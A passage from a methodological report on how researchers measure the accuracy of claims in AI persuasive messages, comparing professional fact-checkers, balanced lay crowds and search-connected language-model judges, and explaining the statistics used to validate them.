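| Different focus | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21 percent. Snopes said "false", but PolitiFact said "mostly false" because their office budgets had risen |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | One said that five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot, the other that only one person died that day |
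| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX's vaccination "unproven", and PolitiFact called it "false" three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American |

A researcher who needs a score for each claim can exclude the 57 mismatched pairs, which raises the share of identical ratings to 75 percent. But the researcher can't exclude the differences of focus, because they are real disagreements about what a claim means and would change its accuracy score. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that look false. Only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles in this study rated a claim "true" or "mostly true", so the two organizations would often have matched by chance. AI persuasive messages contain mostly accurate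 claims, so agreement on them could be higher or lower.

### Why the middle of the scale is hard

Checking a clear-cut claim requires little judgment. For example, if salaries in Congress have not changed since 2009, any competent checker who finds the salary record will conclude that a 21 percent pay raise did not happen.

A claim in the middle of a rating scale usually has a true part and a false part, and no general rule settles how much each should count. Two checkers can find the same documents and accept the same facts but rate a claim differently because one considers whether the words are literally correct and the other whether they leave a false impression. In the case of Trump's environmental awards, for example, checkers could agree about the donated land but disagree on the rating. Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and says that editors'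 standards may gradually shift.

The scale adds to the problem because a checker who is slightly too harsh or too lenient can rate a half-true claim too low or too high, while a plainly false claim already belongs at the bottom of the scale and can only be rated too high.

These disagreements affect an accuracy rate more than you would expect from their number. With a cut-off of 50, a claim counts as inaccurate if one professional scores it 45 and accurate if another scores it 55. Two people who agree on every clear case can therefore report different rates for the same model. A written rule for partly true claims, agreed before rating starts, would probably reduce the difference. It should at least specify whether a misleading but literally correct claim loses points.

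### A professional check of 128 AI claims

Direct human scoring is practical when there are few claims. In an early example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk 2,190 believers out of a conspiracy theory that each had described. Participants' belief fell by about 20 percent, so it mattered whether the model had persuaded them with accurate information.

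The researchers picked representative conversations from each of the 11 main groups of conspiracy theories and hired a professional fact-checker to check every claim the model had made in them. The fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

This is good evidence that false claims were rare in those conversations. If the 128 claims were a random sample, the true share of misleading or false claims could plausibly be as high as 4 percent, but not 20 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because claims from the same conversation are not independent and the conversations were not randomly sampled. Because there was only one fact-checker, it is unknown how many of the 127 verdicts a second one would have shared.

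The result is also weak evidence about political persuasion in general. In nearly all of these conversations, the model argued for the position the evidence supported, often against theories that others had already investigated and refuted at length. A model doing this is less likely to run out of true facts than one defending one side of a disputed policy, which could partly explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found lower accuracy a year later. The two studies also used different models and judges.

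### How a politically balanced crowd works

A *politically balanced crowd* contains equal numbers of people from opposing political sides, and the researcher averages their ratings. The average is more accurate than most members' individual ratings because independent random errors partly cancel, as do political biases that point in opposite directions.

A simple model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose each person's rating is

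rating = t + c + p + e

where t is the score a perfect judge would give, c is an error that everybody shares, p is a political bias and e is the person's own random error. If one party's bias is +15 and the other's is −15, p disappears from the average of a balanced crowd. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so individual errors of about 24 points become an error of about 6 points in a crowd of 16. The shared error, c, stays the same size however many people take part. If an impressive-looking statistic makes everyone rate a claim 20 points too high, the crowd's average will be 20 points too high as well.

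Allen and colleagues tested such crowds on the same 207 articles. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each person only the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles. Participants did no research. Half of them also saw each article's publisher.

When laypeople knew the publisher, the average rating of eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average rating, which was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.62 between two professionals. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve laypeople to reach a similar correlation, 0.57. With 22 laypeople who knew the publisher, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

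On a like-for-like comparison, the 22 amateurs do slightly worse than one professional. The crowd's 0.66 is its correlation with the average of three professionals, which contains less random error than a single professional's rating, while 0.62 is the correlation between individual professionals. A fourth professional of similar quality would correlate with that average at about 0.72, compared with the crowd's 0.66. The crowd would correlate with a single professional at about 0.57, compared with 0.62 between two professionals. The crowd's result is still impressive, given that its members read only a headline and a few lines.

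Crowds also do worse on the articles that professionals disagree about. When most professionals called one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 people who knew the publishers rated the true one higher 86 percent of the time. The rate was 90 to 92 percent for articles on which the professionals were unanimous and 74 to 78 percent for the rest. Crowds are therefore less help with the partly true claims that professionals dispute.

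The main advantage of lay crowds is price. A rating took 36 seconds on average, so ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article. Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking all agreed more with the professionals. Using only one of these groups did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the correlation between professionals, which lowers the cost further.

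### Objections to crowds

The professionals may themselves be biased, in which case a crowd that matches them has only reproduced their bias. Democrats matched them better than Republicans did, which could mean that Democrats judged more accurately or that the professionals leaned left. The gap appeared for non-political articles too, so political bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Balancing the crowd by party at least keeps either party from dominating its average, but this works less well in a country where one side, or one ethnic group, greatly outnumbers another.

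The crowd did substantially better when Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis on an older set of headlines that researchers had picked, so Facebook's articles were evidently harder than usual. This counts against the suspicion that Facebook supplied easy articles to make crowds look good, though Allen and colleagues could not inspect how Facebook had chosen them.

Another worry is that partisans might give false ratings on purpose. Allen and colleagues reply that most people do not care enough about politics to do so, and that dishonest ratings from both sides would tend to cancel out. The risk is greatest on platforms where users choose what to rate, and small in a study that assigns claims to paid raters at random. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the wider research and also concludes that crowds can work despite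 doubts about ordinary people's abilities.

For AI claims, the bigger problem is that lay raters lack the relevant knowledge. Allen and colleagues point out that it is much easier to tell whether the earth is round or a cube than whether the Pacific Ocean's maximum depth is 34,000 or 36,000 feet. Crowds do well with news headlines partly because false ones often sound implausible. A model given an information prompt produces claims more like the one about the ocean's depth. Nobody can tell from general knowledge whether the number of bus passengers in Thornwick rose by 60 percent or 22 percent, and averaging a thousand guesses would not help.

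Letting the crowd search the web can make its judgments less accurate. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* indicates that searching for information about a false article can make people more likely to believe it. If many people find the same poor sources, they all make the same error, and averaging their ratings does not remove it.

### The crowd test in the US election study

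Lin and colleagues used a balanced crowd to check their automated judge, the Perplexity model that had rated the pro-Trump AI as much less accurate than the pro-Harris AI. Critics might have attributed this result to political bias in the judge. The researchers had already compared the model with Allen and colleagues' professionals, who had rated news articles, not the AIs' statements about the candidates.

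Lin and colleagues recruited 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to rate 80 representative AI statements from the experiment, with about 20 people rating each statement. The average rating was 4.37 on a six-point scale, and all 80 statements scored above the midpoint of 3.5. They conclude that the difference between the two AIs cannot be dismissed as the judge's bias.

But these people saw each statement together with Perplexity's evaluation and rated how far they agreed with the evaluation, not how accurate the statement was. In Allen and colleagues' study, people rated statements without seeing any verdict, so its good results do not carry over to this test. A person who knows nothing about a statement has little reason to reject a confident explanation that cites several sources, and survey participants tend to agree with whatever a question proposes.

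An experiment from 2026 suggests how strong this influence can be. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, asked 705 Americans how much they trusted eight political headlines, on a five-point scale. The participants then asked a search-connected chatbot about each headline and rated their trust again. The chatbot was usually right, but its mistakes also changed people's minds:

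| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Average change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot was right. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true. Even an "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust. The sizes of these effects may not apply to Lin and colleagues' test, where participants rated a finished evaluation and did not question a chatbot. The chatbot's mistakes were also not random, and it may have erred mostly on headlines that people found hard to judge.

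The chatbots' political leanings made little difference. He and colleagues configured some to lean left and others to lean right, and both kinds changed the trust of people on either side. This weakens the case for a balanced crowd in Lin and colleagues' test. Balance cancels errors in opposite directions, but if Democrats and Republicans both defer to the evaluation they see, they err in the same direction and averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error.

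An average can also hide a partisan split. If Democrats had given an evaluation 5.2 and Republicans 3.5, the average would be about 4.4, close to the actual result, even with Republicans evenly divided. Separate averages for each party, especially for the evaluations that marked down pro-Trump statements, would show more about bias than the combined figure.

The same 801 people could have provided stronger evidence if they had rated the statements before seeing any verdict. Researchers who prefer to ask about agreement can also show some participants an altered evaluation, with a score of 80 where the model gave 20 and a matching explanation. If people agree with the altered evaluation about as much as with the real one, their agreement is no evidence that the real one is right.

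## Language models as fact-checkers

A language model is fast enough to score every claim in a large study, while professional fact-checkers have time for only a sample. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their automated fact-checker from 1 April to 18 May 2025, averaging about one claim every nine seconds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished their experiment on 31 July 2026 and checked all 12,681 claims from it the next day.

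A model also follows the same written instructions for every claim, which makes its scores easier to compare than those of a changing team of people. But a bad instruction or a gap in the search engine's coverage skews the scores of all the claims it affects in the same way, and averaging can't remove that error.

### One check, step by step

A check starts with a single claim and a written prompt. Suppose the claim is that the number of bus passengers in Thornwick, the invented town from earlier, rose by 60 percent within a year after the town scrapped fares in 2022.

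The model turns the claim into one or more searches, such as "Thornwick bus passenger numbers 2023". A search engine returns a list of pages, and software passes text from some of them to the model. One page might be a council report that gives a rise of 22 percent, and another a campaign group's page that gives 60 percent. The model should give more weight to the report, because the council counts the passengers. It then writes a score (say, 20), a short reason, and links to the pages it used.

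Each of these steps can fail. A badly worded search may return results for the wrong town or year. The search engine may rank the campaign page first and miss the report. If the report is long, the software may give the model the introduction but not the table that contains the number. The model may misread the table, or ignore the pages and rely on what it learned in training. Companies sell the whole process as one product, so researchers usually see the score, the reason and the links, but not the pages that the model received and rejected.

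This kind of check became well known through SAFE, an earlier research system that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 to check long factual answers. SAFE splits an answer into separate facts. For each fact, a language model writes a Google query, reads the results, and can search again before it decides whether the results support the fact. Researchers run every step with their own code, so they can record each query and result, which they usually can't do with a commercial search model.

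SAFE labels facts "supported" or "not supported" rather than scoring them from 0 to 100. "Not supported" can mean that the search results contradict a fact or that they don't mention it. *FactAlign* (2024), which presents a method for training models to be more factual, replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia and compared the results. The two versions' counts of supported facts correlated at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The researchers considered the change harmless, and it probably is for encyclopedia-style topics. The lower correlation for unsupported facts may reflect how few there were, but it would also be expected if some "not supported" verdicts depend on which pages the search can reach.

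### The checkers used on persuasive text

Hackenburg and colleagues used gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web before answering. They set its "search context size" to high, which gives the model more retrieved material to use.

The scores depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the model for a veracity score based on "your knowledge and trustworthy, accurate sources you find online", so it could score a claim from memory even if the pages it found were no help. The prompt defined only the ends of the scale, so the model had to set its own meaning for a 40 or a 60. The prompt also gave it no option to answer "cannot tell".

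The required format puts the score before the explanation, so GPT-4o picks a number before it has written any reasoning, and the explanation can only justify that number. The explanations are still useful for finding errors, but they don't record how the model arrived at the score. A new prompt can ask for the explanation first, so that the model can work through the evidence before it picks a number.

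Lin and colleagues used two models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. They used Sonar Huge 128k-online to rate the messages from the US presidential experiment, but Sonar Pro when they compared automated ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Sonar Pro did well in that comparison, which doesn't establish that Sonar Huge was just as good, although it may have been.

### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

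*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it. It had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings the claim got, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that it did not have enough information.

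Choosing among six labels is much harder than sorting claims into true and false. A random guess is right half the time with two labels but one time in six with six. Neighbouring labels also differ by degree, and the evidence may not settle which one applies. PolitiFact gave the label "false" to a claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and "pants on fire" to a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". Both claims are untrue, so a model could correctly give both a 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, but if it swapped the two labels in this test, it would get both wrong.

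DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims when the researchers merged the labels into true and false. With all six labels, it was right about 47 percent of the "mostly true" claims and only 10 percent of the "true" ones. An accuracy rate with a cut-off of 50 is closer to the test with two labels, so poor results with six labels exaggerate how often a checker would put a claim on the wrong side.

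The test's main measure is *macro F1*. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches. The label's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six labels. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all labels were equally common.

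Without search, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. DeVerna and colleagues then tested whether built-in reasoning, web search, or a curated database of summaries of about 24,000 PolitiFact articles would help. For each claim, the software gave the model the few summaries that most resembled it.

| Type of help | Model | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Average of the reasoning models | +0.06 |
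| Web search | GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Web search | GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search | Two Gemini models | Worse than without search |
| Curated summaries | GPT-4o mini, no search | +0.66 |
| Curated summaries | GPT-4o, already searching | +0.16 |
| Curated summaries | GPT-4o mini, already searching | +0.24 |

DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that search brings only moderate gains is fair as an average, but it understates the gain for GPT-4o, whose search version Hackenburg and colleagues used as a checker. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, gives GPT-4o's score without help as 0.27. Search therefore raised it to about 0.77, a good result with six labels.

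In 46 percent of responses, the search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim it was checking. Among responses with any link, the share was 72 percent. PolitiFact's article states the rating, so the model only had to find and copy it. Few claims in a persuasive conversation have a published fact-check, especially when the prompt asks for facts that the listener is unlikely to know. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how well the same model judges persuasive messages.

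Every curated summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98 percent of claims. With these summaries, the models' scores rose by 233 percent on average, and GPT-4o without web search reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues take this as evidence that models reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. But a model could get most of these claims right by recognizing the matching summary and repeating its verdict. To test whether models can judge evidence, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts from the summaries.

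Curated evidence is still sensible for a persuasion study. A researcher with 60 policy issues could collect the official statistics and parliamentary briefings on each and have the checker consult those before the open web. This would help most with claims about budgets, waiting lists and crime rates, and little with claims about local services, such as one town's buses.

The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and better ones have since replaced them. Results from 2026 are more encouraging, at least on easier material. The search-connected chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments were usually right about political headlines, though published fact-checks may exist for those headlines too. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may not improve automatically as models become more capable. This seems right for claims with no good evidence online, because a more capable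 model still couldn't find any. It seems less likely when evidence exists but is hard to find or interpret, since a better model can run more searches and read longer documents.

### Sources of error and how to detect them

Stanford reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, classed nearly 99 percent of the sources in the test on PolitiFact claims as generally credible. But a credible website can still host a page that is out of date or about something else. The budget that misled the checker about Calderby's bus fares came from the council itself. To find such pages, someone has to open the links for a sample of claims and note each page's date and whether it contains what the explanation reports.

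Readers can check a model's sources only if it links to them. The search version of GPT-4o gave DeVerna and colleagues no links in 36 percent of its responses, and the Gemini models almost never gave any. Hackenburg and colleagues told their checker to "ALWAYS cite sources", which should help. Links can also get lost afterwards. One explanation in Lin and colleagues' supplement, for a pro-Trump passage that scored 0, refers to evidence "in sources such as and multiple other reports". The name of the source is missing, so nobody can check it.

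**A model may find no evidence about a claim and call it false.** The false alarm about Thornwick's fares would arise this way. In these cases, the model gives a low score with an explanation such as "no evidence supports this" and no link to a page that contradicts the claim. Researchers can count these explanations for each prompt to see whether obscure facts account for part of the difference in accuracy between prompts. They can also check those claims with a second search engine to see how many have evidence that the first one missed.

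**Published fact-checks.** A published fact-check is good evidence when a model checks real persuasive messages. It can make tests of the checker misleading, though, because a model that does well on famous claims may not do well on obscure ones. It can also make a checker more reliable on some topics than others, since journalists check presidential candidates far more often than local bus services. A researcher can look for this problem by comparing the checker's agreement with people on claims where it links to a fact-checking site and claims where it doesn't, or can block those sites during testing.

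The sources that OpenAI's search models cited in DeVerna and colleagues' test leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers measured lean by who had shared links to each website on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact itself scored about −0.3. This scale measures a site's audience, not its content, so a neutral government website would count as left-leaning if Democrats shared it more. The lean might come from the model, the search engine, or a real difference in accuracy between left- and right-leaning sources. The researchers did not test whether the lean changed the models' verdicts.

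To see whether the gap between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris AIs would recur, Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening messages to a sample of the participants. The pro-Trump messages again scored lower, by 49 points on average, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of one persuading model. It could still come from bias in the ratings, because the same Sonar model rated all the messages.

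A direct test for political bias would use pairs of claims that are known to be true or false and differ mainly in which party they favor. For example, a researcher could take true statements from official statistics about jobs created under a Democratic and a Republican president, then change the figures by the same proportion to make false versions. An unbiased checker should make about as many mistakes on claims that favor one party as on claims that favor the other. If it marked more true pro-Republican claims as false, or more false pro-Democratic claims as true, that would indicate a lean to the left.

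A model used as a judge may rate text more favorably when it resembles the model's own writing, or accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood in training. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o as one of the persuaders and as the extractor, and a version of GPT-4o as the judge. Extraction probably reduces any bias toward a model's style, because GPT-4o rewrote every model's claims in its own words before the judge saw them, but it doesn't prevent the judge from accepting falsehoods that both models learned.

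The results show no sign of strong favoritism, though a smaller preference could still exist. In one experiment, the judge rated more than 30 percent of claims by GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, as inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Meta model. It also scored a newer version of GPT-4o well below an older one.

Two judges from different companies can reveal it. Suppose an OpenAI judge gives OpenAI's claims an average of 85 and Google's 80, while a Google judge gives them 80 and 83. The first judge puts OpenAI 5 points ahead and the second puts it 3 points behind:

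(85 − 80) − (80 − 83) = 8

A real difference in accuracy would affect both judges' ratings and cancel out of this sum. If one judge were harsher overall, that would cancel out too. The remaining 8 points suggest that at least one judge favors its own company's claims, but they don't show which one.

The judge and the persuader can also share sources. The persuading system in Lin and colleagues' US experiment combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model, and another Perplexity model judged it. Its opening messages scored 66 on average, while GPT-4o alone scored 54 when writing to the same kind of participants. Most likely, the system scored higher because searching helped it find real facts. But if it took a wrong figure from a web page, a judge with a similar search engine might find the same page and confirm the figure. Rescoring a few hundred messages with another company's search model would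 show how much of the 12-point advantage remains.

**Variation between runs.** A model can score the same claim differently from one run to the next, because its wording is partly random and the search may return different pages. Lin and colleagues had Sonar Pro rate each of 207 news articles three times. They report a reliability of 0.98 for the average of the three ratings, where 1 means that all differences in the scores reflect differences between articles. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.94 for a single rating, which is still very high.

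A checker can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it finds the same outdated budget three times. Even when its scores are reliable overall, those near the cut-off can cross it from one run to the next. Scores for single claims may also vary more than scores for whole articles, because one missing page can decide the verdict. The simplest way to measure this is to score a few hundred claims twice and report how many cross the cut-off.

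### Why dates matter

A language model that checks facts by searching the web may rate the same claim differently on different days, because new statistics replace old ones, site owners edit or delete pages, and journalists publish new fact-checks.

A checker can also misjudge a claim if the facts change between the conversation and the check. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments began on 4 December 2024, but the checking did not start until the following April. If a model said in December that a hospital waiting list had reached its highest level ever, the checker may have compared this with the figures for February. The researchers told the extractor to keep any dates in a message, but people rarely date statements about the present, and the checking prompt did not include the date of the conversation. An explanation that relies on figures published after the conversation is a sign of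 this error. Adding the conversation's date to the prompt would prevent much of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr largely avoided the problem by checking their claims within a week of the conversations.

The model used as a checker may also change or become unavailable. DeVerna and colleagues warn that companies update their models, so the same test may later give different results. They report the exact version they used, gpt-4o-search-preview-2025-03-11. A model name without the date may refer to a newer version a few months later. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the original check.

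Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had to deal with several of these problems in August 2026, when they used the same two models, prompts and scoring rules as Hackenburg and colleagues so that they could compare results. They could not recreate the web as it was in spring 2025, and they note that differences between the studies may come partly from what was online. Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement also doesn't give the extractor's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible. A different temperature might add or drop some borderline claims, but it is unlikely to change an average much.

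Keeping the old checker becomes a bigger problem over time. The 2026 study used GPT-5.6 as the persuader and the much older GPT-4o as the judge. A line in the extraction prompt suggests that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it had to rely entirely on searches to check claims about almost three years of events. It may also miss subtle errors by a more capable model. Some of the high accuracy that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found could therefore be due to a weaker judge.

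Researchers can run both an old and a new checker on the same sample of claims. If the old one accepts 95 percent of 500 claims and the new one accepts 90 percent, changing checkers alone could account for about five points of any difference from an earlier study. Researchers can also save the web pages the checker used, so they can give a later model the same evidence even if the pages are no longer online.

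### What a report should state

Another team can repeat or audit an automated check only if the report includes:

- the exact name and version of each model, including the one that extracted the claims
- the full prompts, with the order in which the model gives its score and its explanation
- the temperature, or a statement that the model has no such setting
- the search settings, including how much text the model received and any blocked websites
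- the dates of the conversations and of the checks, and whether the checker knew the date of the conversation
- what the points on the scale mean, and what the checker should do when it finds no evidence
- how many times the checker rated each claim, and how the researchers combined the ratings
- which model the researchers compared with human fact-checkers, if it was not the one that produced the main scores
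- how many responses failed, and what happened to them (DeVerna and colleagues received 1,035 responses in a broken format and used another model to recover the labels)
- the score, explanation and links for every claim, with saved copies of the pages where copyright allows

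## Testing an automated fact-checker against people

Hackenburg et al. and Lin et al. each compared an automated fact-checker with professional fact-checkers and found close agreement. Neither team reported how often the model passed a false claim or flagged a true one. Readers need both error rates to judge whether a measured difference in accuracy between two prompts or models is real.

### The test on 198 persuasive messages

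Hackenburg and colleagues recruited two professional fact-checkers through the KSJ fact-checking project and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Both received the same 198 messages, all written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They counted the claims in each message and scored every claim and the message as a whole from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' figures for each message and correlated the averages with the automated fact-checker's figures.

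| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model and average of both people | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Model and fact-checker A | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Model and fact-checker B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A and fact-checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The model agreed with each person on accuracy at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. But the result depends a lot on the rater. If the researchers had hired only A, they would have reported a correlation of 0.69 for accuracy.

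Errors in the people's ratings also lower the model's correlation with them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for the average of two people's ratings that correlate at 0.67. If the two people's errors are independent, even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.90, the square root of 0.80. The model's correlation of 0.84 is not far below that.

The test compared averages for whole messages, but the published accuracy rates count single claims. Suppose a message contains one true and one false claim, and the model scores the true one 0 and the false one 100. The message's average is still the correct 50, so this test would record perfect agreement. Most real errors won't cancel out completely, but agreement on single claims could well be lower than 0.84.

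### The test on 207 news articles

Lin and colleagues had Perplexity's Sonar Pro rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated for Allen and colleagues. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.83).

Lin and colleagues compare this with the correlation between individual professionals, which was 0.62. A fairer benchmark is the correlation a fourth professional would have with the same average, which is roughly 0.72. They also report that the model's correlation with single professionals averaged 0.69, which is still higher than the professionals' correlation with each other, but by a smaller margin.

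They then used *AUC* (area under the curve) to measure how well the model separated true articles from the rest. An article counted as true if "true" was the professionals' most common verdict. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen article that isn't true, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

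| Articles | Number | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals unanimous | 114 | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Professionals divided | 93 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| All | 207 | 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.94 |

When the professionals disagreed, the model put about one pair in five in the wrong order. These errors may be due as much to the articles as to the model, since the "right" order for those pairs is only the majority's verdict.

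The reliability of 0.98 that Lin and colleagues report for the model's three ratings of each article is an *intraclass correlation*. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between articles and how much from differences between repeated ratings of the same article. In simplified form, for the average of k ratings:

intraclass correlation = V(articles) / (V(articles) + V(repeats)/k)

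V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the articles' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a value of 0.98 would mean that a single rating typically varied by about 7 points from run to run.

A mistake that the model repeats in every run tends to raise this figure. If the model gives a true article a score of 10 in all three runs, the formula counts that as a real difference between this article and the others.

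The larger problem is that news articles differ from persuasive dialogue. A model can use the reputation of an article's publisher as a clue, as Allen and colleagues' lay raters seem to have done, but a sentence in a chat has no publisher. Facebook had also flagged these articles for fact-checking, so published verdicts may exist for some of them. Lin and colleagues also scored the US election messages with a different model, Sonar Huge. Their test is good evidence that search-connected models can judge news about as well as a professional, but weaker evidence about the 22.5-point difference in accuracy that they measured between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris AIs.

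### Why a high correlation is not enough

A constant bias in a model's scores doesn't change their correlation with people's scores, but it can greatly change the share of claims rated accurate. Suppose people score five claims at 95, 85, 65, 60 and 20, and a model scores each one 20 points lower, at 75, 65, 45, 40 and 0. The correlation is 1, but with a cut-off of 50, 80 percent of the claims count as accurate by people's scores and only 40 percent by the model's. AUC has the same weakness because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gave every true claim 45 and every false claim 40, its AUC would be 1, but no claims would count as accurate at the same cut-off.

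The choice of sample matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their 198 messages so that the model's accuracy scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the number of claims from 0 to 10. Ordinary messages mostly score high. Telling a 95 from a 10 is easier than telling a 95 from an 85, so an even spread produces a higher correlation than ordinary messages would. If the model's errors are equally large at every point on the scale, the correlation in ordinary messages is

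r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the test sample and u is the standard deviation of scores in ordinary messages divided by that in the sample. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who used the same checker in 2026, report that 70 percent of their claims scored between 90 and 100, and their full breakdown implies a standard deviation of roughly 15. With those figures, a correlation of 0.84 falls to 0.63, although the checker is exactly as good as before. Hackenburg and colleagues' own scores were lower on average and probably more varied, so their drop would be smaller.

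An even spread of scores was still a sensible choice. A random sample of 198 claims from the 2026 study would have included only about nine that scored 50 or below, far too few to learn how the checker handles false claims. But the correlation from an evenly spread sample doesn't apply to ordinary messages.

Percentage agreement and kappa have problems of their own when most claims are accurate. *The AI's Poker Face*, a persuasion study from October 2026, has a useful example. Its model judge coded rhetorical techniques, not accuracy, in a test set of 19 cases. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) lists the judge's false positives and its misses separately, next to the usual summary figures:

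| Technique | Agreement with human coder | Kappa | Judge saw it, human didn't | Human saw it, judge didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 89.5% | 0.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence | 78.9% | 0.27 | 4 | 0 |
| Hedging | 78.9% | 0.27 | 0 | 4 |

For questions, kappa is 0 despite 89.5 percent agreement. The human coder found questions in all 19 cases, so a judge who answered "yes" equally often but at random would have agreed just as much. Evidence and hedging have the same agreement and kappa, but the judge found too much evidence and too little hedging. Only the last two columns show the direction of these errors, which a researcher needs to tell whether an accuracy rate is too high or too low.

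Hackenburg and colleagues compared the checker with people on messages from only one model, then used it to judge messages from 19 models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that the checker rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. That gap is one of the main pieces of evidence for a tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy, yet nobody has reported how well the checker agrees with people about the newer version's claims.

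Rauchfleisch and Jungherr relied on the same 2025 test for claims by GPT-5.6. Their checker gave only 4.3 percent of claims a score of 50 or below, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 4.3 percent of the true claims, unless a large share of all the claims was false. The result doesn't limit how many false claims the checker missed, and there could be hundreds among the 12,136 claims that it scored above 50.

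### How error rates change a comparison

Suppose a checker flags 80 percent of false claims (its *detection rate*) and 5 percent of true ones (its *false-alarm rate*). Researchers use it on 1,000 claims written under a storytelling prompt and 1,000 written under an information prompt. Of these, 10 percent of the storytelling claims and 30 percent of the information claims are actually false.

| | Storytelling prompt | Information prompt |
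|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 300 |
| False claims flagged (80%) | 80 | 240 |
| True claims | 900 | 700 |
| True claims flagged (5%) | 45 | 35 |
| Reported inaccuracy | 12.5% | 27.5% |

The reported gap is 15 percentage points, but the true gap is 20. The checker overstates the share of false claims for the storytelling prompt because it raises 45 false alarms and misses only 20 false claims. It understates the share for the information prompt because it misses 60 false claims and raises only 35 false alarms. As long as the checker's error rates are the same for both prompts, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.75 here). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

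The size and direction of the bias depend on the true accuracy of the claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the figure is above that. The checker in the table switches from overstating to understating at 80 percent.

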